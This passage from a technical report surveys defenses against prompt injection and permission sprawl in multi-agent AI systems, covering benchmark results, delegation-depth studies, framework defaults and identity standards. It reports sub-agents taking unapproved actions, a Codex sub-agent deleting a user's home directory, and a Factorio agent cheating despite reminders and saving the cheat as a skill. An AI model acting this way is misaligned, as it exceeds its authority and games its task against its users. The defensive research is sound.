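The method is also limited because it inserts the attack at one fixed moment, whereas a real attacker could wait, mix harmful steps with useful ones or try something else after a refusal. Muruaga did write 23 attacks for an adversary who knows the whole design. The results all matched the model's predictions, including the known weakness to attacks split over two sessions. No outside team has tried to devise better attacks.

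Suresh and Gao took the more common approach of letting the model respond to each injection when they tested AgentCap. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, running each combination once.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Ordinary tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7 of 97 |
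| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 2 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 1 of 51 |

Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. In others, the attacker changed a value that the policy did not protect, or supplied it through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

The zeros for GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but the test conditions were favorable. Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each setting after reading the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks. An operator whose users can ask for anything would not know the tasks in advance. Suresh and Gao did follow good practice by fixing the policies before the test and including no rules against particular injections. They have not tested attackers who adapt to the defense.

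### Comparisons with Progent

The only direct comparisons between tested systems here are with Progent, an earlier system that checks an agent's tool calls against programmable rules. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Suresh and Gao found that AgentCap and Progent let through about the same share of attacks, but agents completed more tasks with AgentCap. They finished 78.4% of ordinary tasks with AgentCap and 68.0% with Progent. When an attack was present, they finished 74.9% with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent.

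In Muruaga's comparison, by contrast, neither his system nor Progent let any attack through, and Progent's agents completed more tasks, by a weighted average of 1.6 percentage points.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the policies were written. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand but had GPT-4o generate Progent's as each task ran, and the generated policies often blocked legitimate values that it had not predicted. Muruaga used handwritten policies for Progent. The two comparisons also used different agent models. Together, the results suggest that a good policy may matter as much as the choice of system.

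In both cases, the designer of one system ran a competitor's released code, which is better than comparing published numbers but is not independent testing. None of the works discussed here reports that an outside group has repeated its results.

### The cost in completed tasks

Muruaga measured how his defense affected task completion on 949 AgentDojo pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaging three runs. The defense requires a person to approve high-impact actions. In the strict version of the test, it refused all such actions. In the interactive version, the test software simulated a person who approved them. The table shows the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

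| Setting | No defense | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Weighted by the number of pairs, the task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points with the strict version and 8.6 with the interactive version. Agents completed about 84% of tasks without the defense, so the strict version stopped roughly one in six tasks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the interactive version, which allows approval, stopped one in ten. Approval by real people would be more disruptive than in the simulation, because they take time to answer and sometimes refuse a legitimate request.

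AgentCap's losses on ordinary tasks look smaller, at 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, but they amount to between one and seven tasks in single runs, so chance could account for much of the variation. Under attack, the change in its completion rate ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 4.2. A gain is possible because an agent that cannot follow the injected instruction may return to its task.

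Whether such losses are acceptable depends on what the agent does. A company might accept one failed task in ten from an agent that can make payments, but not from one that only searches public websites. None of these figures isolates the losses caused by lineage tokens, depth limits or short-lived credentials.

### Tests with several levels of agents

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a user's restrictions still hold after a task is delegated, when nobody is attacking the system. As an example of the danger, it cites a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

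Their benchmark has 600 office tasks. In each, the agent must do some preparatory work but may not take certain other actions until the user approves them. For example, an agent may have to draft a referral letter while also having a tool that could fax it. The researchers ran the tasks with a single agent, with groups of equal agents, and with one to three levels of supervisors above the workers. They used six configurations of models and recorded 90,000 runs, with and without defenses.

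A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The extra levels raised the share of completed tasks by only 4.6 points. Groups of equal agents took reserved actions in fewer than 1% of tasks but completed 86.1% of the work on average, compared with 97.1% for the hierarchies.

This is the best evidence so far for limiting delegation depth, but it does not isolate the effect of depth. The deepest trees also had more workers (up to eight instead of two) and more messages between agents, so Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the structure as a whole.

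One of the two defenses tested compared every pending tool call with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions in all six model configurations and lowered the task completion rate by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other used a policy that could only become narrower as it passed down the chain. In the worst configuration, it blocked 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required. The largest drop in the task completion rate was 36.3 percentage points.

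A likely reason is that agents later in the chain cannot restore a permission that an earlier one dropped by mistake. If the orchestrator fails to give the research agent access to the supplier files it needs, no agent further down can read them either.

The result gives some support to Hardt's preference for judging each request against the user's mission, but it doesn't settle the dispute over attenuation. None of the tasks included an attacker who might word a harmful request to appear to fit the mission. A different way of choosing the narrower policy might also block much less work.

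*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses the ClawArena-Team benchmark to measure how well orchestrators choose permissions. In the benchmark, an orchestrator must create sub-agents and decide which tools and files each may use. One measure is precision, which falls when the orchestrator grants access that a sub-agent does not need. For file access, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached 35.4% precision, and a smaller model in the same family reached 21.7%.

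The researchers then trained both models on examples built from written procedures that specify which tools and files each step needs. The larger model's precision rose to 59.5% for files and from 59.9% to 73.3% for tools. It also completed more tasks, 56.6% compared with 45.0%, while granting less access. Training the same model instead on other researchers' examples of agents collaborating or using tools lowered its file precision to 22–24%.

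These results show that the prototype tests assumed permissions had already been limited to what each task needed. Prakash's verifier received a token already limited to search, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker received an exact list of the actions in each task. If an orchestrator grants the search worker access to every supplier file, a perfect verifier will enforce that grant.

### The missing experiment

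Nobody has yet run the same multi-agent tasks with and without each of the three controls. Surapani and colleagues describe narrowing authority at each delegation step as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The prototype tests have not settled the matter, because their baselines usually have no protection and their defenses combine several measures.

A suitable experiment could switch the controls on and off separately, which gives eight combinations. The models, tasks, starting permissions and total budget would stay the same. Some runs would contain attacks and others would not, so that the experiment measured both prevented harm and lost work. Each control would also need a test suited to its purpose:

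- For lineage tokens, investigators would receive the records of a harmful run and try to identify the responsible agents. The measures would be their accuracy and the time they took.
- For depth limits, the experiment would vary the number of levels while holding the number of agents constant, which *MasDrift* did not do.
- For short-lived credentials, an attacker would try to use copied credentials at different times, including after the task had ended, and in some runs would control an agent that can renew its own.

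About 200 runs with a control and 200 without it would usually be enough to detect a drop in the rate of harmful actions from 20% to 10%. Rarer harms would require far more runs, but Xu and colleagues have already done 90,000. If the agents were placed in two companies, with a real authorization server between them, the experiment would also measure the delays that tests on one machine leave out. The attackers should come from a team that had no part in designing the controls, and they should be free to adapt to them.

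## Deployed frameworks, surveys and standards

Several products already let agents start sub-agents, and their developers have had to choose limits without the results of that experiment. Five show the range of choices. OpenClaw and ZeroClaw are open-source programs for running agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are coding tools, and Prime Agent is an open-source runtime for tasks that can last for days. Their settings control tools, spending, and the depth and width of delegation. None of the settings described here gives a sub-agent a signed lineage token or a credential that expires with its task.

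### Depth and width

Most of these products count the main agent as depth 0. The research agent in the supplier example is then at depth 1 and the search worker at depth 2, so the chain needs a depth limit of at least 2.

In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gave a default nesting limit of 5, the highest value an operator could choose. Agents below the limit get tools for starting children and checking on them, and agents at the limit get neither. Each agent may have five active children by default, and a global cap allows eight sub-agents to run at once. OpenClaw says the limit on children is meant to prevent runaway fan-out, but like other caps on concurrent agents, it doesn't limit how many can be started in total.

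OpenAI's *Subagents* describes similar settings for Codex, which limit nesting depth and the number of agent threads open at once. A sample configuration that OpenAI published by June 2026 sets them to 1 and 6. *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (2026), an independent guide despite its title, lists the same values as defaults. With a depth of 1, the research agent could not start the search worker. By September, OpenAI had also documented a cap on threads per session and a switch that turns off multi-agent tools.

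Claude Code did not let sub-agents start their own sub-agents until version 2.1.172, released on June 9, 2026. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* reports that the new limit was five levels and that the official documentation still described the old rule. Kelly's *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, a post on Waxell's blog, lists the defaults for Anthropic's agent-building kit as three levels, 20 concurrent sub-agents and no spending cap. The kit's level limit may differ from Claude Code's, or Anthropic may have changed the limit between the two accounts. Either way, operators need to check the installed version.

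A ZeroClaw agent can hand over work by starting a temporary copy of itself, which may not start another copy. It can also delegate to a different agent that the operator has configured, up to a default depth of 3. As of June 2026, ZeroClaw's *Delegation & SubAgents* describes each scheduled job as a new main agent, which may start one level of copies. If a copy could schedule a job, it could therefore get around the ban on copies starting copies.

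| Product | Date | Default depth limit | Limit on children | Room for the supplier chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | September 2026 | 5 | 5 active per agent, 8 running in total | Yes, with three levels to spare |
| ZeroClaw, copies of the parent | June 2026 | 1 | None listed | No |
| ZeroClaw, other configured agents | June 2026 | 3 | None listed | Yes, if the operator allows delegation |
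| Claude Code | June 2026 | 5 | A cap on concurrent agents | Yes, with three levels to spare |
| Codex | June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads | No |
| Prime Agent | August 2026 | None described | None described | Yes |

Prime Agent lets the model decide the shape of its sub-agent tree. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-day run in which Claude Sonnet 5 played Factorio, a game about building factories. The tree grew wider rather than deeper. The main agent started 633 sub-agents in 149 batches of about four, and never had more than seven active at once.

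In the run on Fermat's Last Theorem, researchers had fixed the agents' roles beforehand. The model in the Factorio run decided how to divide the work itself, so that run is better evidence of how a tree grows when an agent makes that choice, though it is only one run of one model on a game. But Codex's default limits would have allowed nearly the same run with slightly smaller batches, because neither a depth of 1 nor a cap on open threads restricts the total number of sub-agents.

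Many of these limits are meant to control spending or machine load rather than protect the user's authority. The Codex guide recommends staying at depth 1 because deeper delegation multiplies resource use. Prime Agent adds up the costs of the main agent and all its descendants so that delegation stays visible when researchers compare models. An operator who raises a depth limit because the budget allows it may not notice that another level of agents now has the user's file access. The settings that directly serve security are the restrictions on tools and sandboxes, which depend mostly on what a child agent inherits.

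### What a child inherits

By default, a sub-agent usually gets what its parent has. In Codex, a custom sub-agent inherits its parent's sandbox, MCP servers and skills unless the developer sets them in a file. OpenAI's sample configuration shows how to narrow them. It defines a read-only explorer, a reviewer, and a documentation researcher with its own MCP server. For the supplier report, a developer could write a similar file for the search worker before the task begins.

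Anthropic's kit also passes on every tool available to sub-agents if the developer leaves the list empty. Developers can remove tools in bulk, using one pattern for every tool from a single MCP server and another for every MCP tool. Anthropic gives security and cost as reasons to define sub-agents, which let developers enforce limits on tools and send simple tasks to a cheaper model.

A copy in ZeroClaw inherits the most: the parent's identity, security policy, tools, access to memory and store of secrets. If the supplier orchestrator started the research agent this way, it could send email, and any memories it saved would belong to the orchestrator. The two can be told apart only in the logs. ZeroClaw calls this "a thin signal", because an operator has to notice a new session key partway through the parent's turn.

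ZeroClaw's code can already give a sub-agent less authority than its parent. It compares the sub-agent's proposed policy with the parent's on points such as permitted commands, accessible folders and daily cost, and rejects any policy that would give the sub-agent more authority. In the June release, however, this attenuation check never rejects anything, because both parts of the code that start sub-agents do so without narrowing their authority. Operators have no setting to change this.

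ZeroClaw handles spending better. It counts a copy's actions and costs toward the same hourly and daily limits as its parent's, so an agent cannot escape the limits by starting more copies. This is a working example of one account shared by a whole tree of agents. But the account covers a day rather than a task, so one runaway supplier report could use up the money for the agent's other work that day.

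By default, a ZeroClaw agent cannot delegate to a different agent. If an operator turns delegation on, the two agents must still have the same risk profile, which is a named set of permissions. This stops an agent with a "hardened" profile from gaining the permissions of a "permissive" one by passing work to it. But it also blocks delegation to an agent with fewer permissions, which is the kind of delegation attenuation involves. For example, an orchestrator that may search, read files and send email cannot delegate to an agent whose profile allows only searching.

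OpenClaw identifies each sub-agent by a session key that includes the agent ID it runs under. It then loads the credentials for that ID and adds a shared set as a fallback. An operator could give a sub-agent its own ID and credentials, but the sub-agent could still use anything in the shared set. The OpenClaw project acknowledges that it does not yet support fully isolated credentials for each agent.

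A child in OpenClaw also keeps a copy of the tool permissions that applied to the user who made the request. If the operator withdraws that user's permission to send email while the research agent is running, the agent keeps the old permission unless another current restriction forbids email or a new outside message to the agent makes OpenClaw look up the user's permissions again. If the operator lowers the depth limit, however, agents that are already running lose their tools for starting children.

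In Prime Agent, access to files, networks and credentials depends on the runtime's environment. If that environment contains a key for sending email, every agent in the tree can use it. Each session has a stable identifier and a record of its parent, so an investigator can reconstruct the tree, but an outside mail service has no access to this information.

| Product | Tools by default | How the runtime identifies a child | Credentials |
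|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The requester's permissions when the child starts, within current limits | A session key under an agent ID | Those of the agent ID, plus a shared set |
| ZeroClaw, copies of the parent | All the parent's, except switching models | The parent's identity, with a separate log entry | The parent's |
| Claude Code | All that sub-agents can use | A separate conversation | Can include the parent's open connections |
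| Codex | The parent's sandbox and MCP servers | A separate thread | Can include the parent's MCP servers |
| Prime Agent | The main agent's | A session identifier and a parent identifier | Those of the environment |

### Stopping a tree of agents

OpenClaw has the clearest form of cascading cancellation among these products. Cancelling an orchestrator also cancels the agents below it. Resetting a conversation cancels its unfinished sub-agents, and if any don't stop, OpenClaw reports the failure before it clears anything. Otherwise, a user who saw an empty conversation would reasonably assume that the agents had stopped.

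Cancelling a run does not revoke its credentials. If an attacker has copied the search worker's key, the key keeps working after OpenClaw stops the worker, and someone has to revoke it with the service that issued it.

In ZeroClaw, a parent waits for its copy to finish, so the two normally end together, but the parent cannot set a time limit for the copy. Prime Agent keeps sessions running after the user disconnects and can restore them after a restart. That is useful for a week-long task, but the agent may need credentials that last all week.

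Stopping an agent also does not remove what it has saved. In another Factorio run, an agent found a command that put resources directly into its machines. It used this shortcut despite a recurring reminder not to cheat, and stored it as a reusable skill. An agent can make such a skill available to later sessions, so it would outlast any credential the first agent held. Karten and colleagues conclude that a safe deployment needs narrow permissions, an independent check on results and a way to roll back skills learned from bad behavior.

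### Agent identity products

Identity companies are extending the products that manage employees' accounts to cover agents as well. Most of this work concerns the first step of delegation, from a person or company to one agent.

In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) gives an example with Google's Agent Development Kit. For each server, Stevens chooses whether the agent acts as the employee or as itself. The agent uses a token to make one query on the employee's behalf, but uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The backend sends email only after approval.

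Unit 42 also recommends this kind of approval, but it protects the company only if the person approving checks the recipient. The example does not specify which identity a sub-agent would use if the orchestrator passed it the query.

IDMWORKS's *Governing AI Agents in Okta, Ping, SailPoint, and Saviynt* (2026) compares four established identity companies, finds that most platforms solve only part of the problem, and recommends combining several layers. The problem is difficult partly because an agent may act for a user, a system or another agent, and may change tools partway through a task.

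WorkOS, which sells login and access software, is blunter about longer chains, warning companies whose designs depend on them to "expect to pioneer". The warning deserves some weight because WorkOS would gain by claiming that its products already handled the problem.

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) similarly notes that cloud platforms can already give an agent its own short-lived token, but most agents still act under an employee's name. It describes the delegation chain as one that "nobody enforces yet". That description fits the settings of the five products above, but prototypes such as AgentCap do enforce the chain.

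### Surveys of agent credentials

The best-informed account of current practice comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its February 2026 paper on agent identity received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post that Fisher (2026) wrote with Galluzzo, draws on those responses and on talks with companies. It describes people sharing their own passwords and keys with agents as a common pattern.

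These responses came from people and companies that chose to reply, rather than from a survey, and many presumably had a product or a standard to promote. They are good evidence that specialists are familiar with the practice, but they cannot show what share of companies follow it, and the post gives no percentages.

Companies that sell remedies give more precise numbers. Okta, one of the largest identity companies, writes that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges and that the risk grows at every hop. Its summary gives no sample, method or definition of "excessive". The figure also covers all non-human identities, including ordinary service accounts, so it does not measure AI agents or sub-agents specifically.

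Okta describes Unit 42's session smuggling attack as a vulnerability in which a parent agent carries out a stock trade with "no prompt and no visibility". Unit 42 had only demonstrated the attack, and the financial assistant's log showed every step.

Okta's claim that each handoff "multiplies access" needs a qualification too. Under plain inheritance, no agent gains a permission that its parent lacked. What grows is the number of agents that an attacker could use. If each of *n* agents has the same permission, and an attacker misleads each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that the attacker reaches the permission is

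1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 3% for three agents and 9.6% for ten. Agents that read the same web page are not independent, so the true figure could be lower. If the search worker cannot send email, the calculation for email excludes it.

A useful survey would have to ask about sub-agents separately, because a company that runs ZeroClaw could truthfully answer that each of its configured agents has its own identity, even though every temporary copy uses its parent's. A scan of the company's systems could find old or overly broad keys, but it couldn't distinguish a key shared by four agents from a key used by one.

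### What NIST recommends

NIST's work on agent identity so far consists of questions and advice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that demonstrates how companies can apply security standards. In it, NIST asks how a company should identify its agents, whether those identities should be temporary or fixed, and how to issue and revoke keys.

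The August post is more definite and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also recommends that short-lived agents have equally short-lived credentials. NIST thinks much of this is already possible with OAuth, SPIFFE and proof of possession, but expects those standards to need further development for agents.

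Four other points in the post bear on delegation:

- People often leave API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.
- Newer authorization software does not by itself produce narrow permissions. Companies have struggled to write those for years, and agents make broad ones more dangerous because they work quickly and try unexpected routes.
- An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account can act as that employee. A sandbox would limit what the agent can reach.
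- People who receive too many approval requests begin to click "allow" without reading.

The last point is a problem for several defenses discussed earlier, including Unit 42's advice to confirm sensitive actions and the interactive version of *Bounded Agents*. Attackers already exploit the same weakness in logins by sending an employee repeated requests until the employee accepts one. If ten search workers in the supplier example each ran 20 queries and asked for approval of every one, the user would see 200 requests before the one that mattered, for the email with the price list.

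NIST mentions one remedy, an approved "flight plan", in which a person reviews an agent's intended actions together. For the supplier report, the user could approve the searches, the files and a single email recipient at the start. The runtime would then request further approval only for actions outside the plan. Such a plan resembles AAuth's mission, but a list of actions leaves less to interpret.

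In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The August post on agents had promised principles for durable designs, and the next one, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on October 27. NIST also plans further publications and an online collection of resources from the NCCoE project. A demonstration with working software would be more useful to developers than another list of principles, particularly if it included an agent that starts other agents.

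### Other official and industry bodies

Other bodies broadly agree on the first steps. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies also treats each agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. ZeroClaw's copies don't meet this standard, nor would any sub-agents that share a connection.

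In a 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South called for delegated authority in place of impersonation and listed recursive delegation as unsolved. In a March 2026 reply to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect and what developers have implemented. Agent builders want detailed decisions from an identity system that is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

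The IETF has many proposals for filling this gap, but they do not have equal standing. A working group may adopt an individual's draft, meaning its members agree to develop it together. The draft becomes a standard only after further review and publication.

| Document | Standing | What it offers for a chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Published standard since 2020 | Names the current actor and can list earlier ones |
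| Transaction Tokens | Adopted by the OAuth working group | Carries the user's identity and the purpose of a request from service to service |
| AAuth | Individual draft | Keeps the chain with a server that represents the user |
| PEDIGREE | Individual draft | Requires each child's authority to fit within its parent's |

When a request from outside a company passes through several internal services, the later ones may be unable to identify the user who started it. With Transaction Tokens, a central service issues a short-lived signed token that travels with the request. NIST mentions this work as a way to carry authorization through chains of people and agents and narrow it at each delegation.

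For the supplier report, such a token could show the file server that the request began with this user and this task. It is designed for systems that trust the same issuer, so a credit agency outside the company would have no reason to accept it. An individual draft from 2025 proposed adding one field for the agent and another for the person or system it acts for. These fields would identify the search worker and the user but leave out the research agent between them.

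The AAuth and PEDIGREE drafts differ on whether authority must narrow at every hop. A company that adopted either one now might have to change its software if the IETF chose a different approach or dropped the subject.

### Obstacles to adoption

The first obstacle is that many tools accept only an ordinary API key. An orchestrator may create a restricted token for the search worker, but if the search service doesn't accept it, the worker still has to use the company's key. A credential broker is a good interim solution because the company can install one without waiting for the search service to change, but the company then has to write the broker's checks for every service.

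Framework makers could remove some of the difficulty. OpenClaw could stop adding shared credentials to agents that have their own, and ZeroClaw could give operators a setting for the narrowing its code already supports. Neither change would require a new standard or an outside company's cooperation.

Delegation between companies requires a shared format. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. OpenClaw's session keys and Prime Agent's parent identifiers work only inside their own runtimes, so a file server at another company could not use them to verify a delegation chain. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that one agent may act for several people in a single task, which makes even an internal record harder to keep.

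Besides adopting a common token format, the companies would have to agree on what the permissions mean, whose keys to trust and who can revoke a token. If "read supplier files" includes bank details at one company but not at another, a verifier could accept a valid token and still reveal too much. Companies that already share a contract and an identity provider are therefore likely to reach agreement sooner than companies that share neither.

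The third obstacle is the work of writing narrow permissions. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST's August post mentions, lets a program ask for something more specific than a general scope. A request to send the finished supplier report might contain these details:

```
{
  "type": "email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipients": ["user@company.example"],
  "max_messages": 1
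}
```

This kind of limit on recipients would have prevented the price-list leak. But the mail service has to define and enforce the fields for recipients and number of messages, and someone has to set their values. The user may know the recipient at the start of this task, but in other tasks the agent's job is to find out whom to contact.

A company with 12 kinds of sub-agent and 40 tools has 480 combinations to allow or forbid, and it must also decide which files or recipients each tool may reach. It has to review these decisions whenever a tool changes. Leaving a field empty is quicker, and in Codex and Anthropic's kit the child then inherits from its parent. Orchestrators could choose the permissions themselves, but the models in *From Procedures to Permissions* often granted access that their sub-agents didn't need.

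Developers will probably keep the broad defaults as long as those are the quickest way to get an agent working. NIST makes the same point about consumers, whom it expects to keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one. If an empty field gave a sub-agent no tools, a developer who forgot to fill it in would notice within minutes, because the sub-agent would fail. Under the present defaults, the sub-agent works, and the developer may not learn of the extra permissions until someone misuses them.
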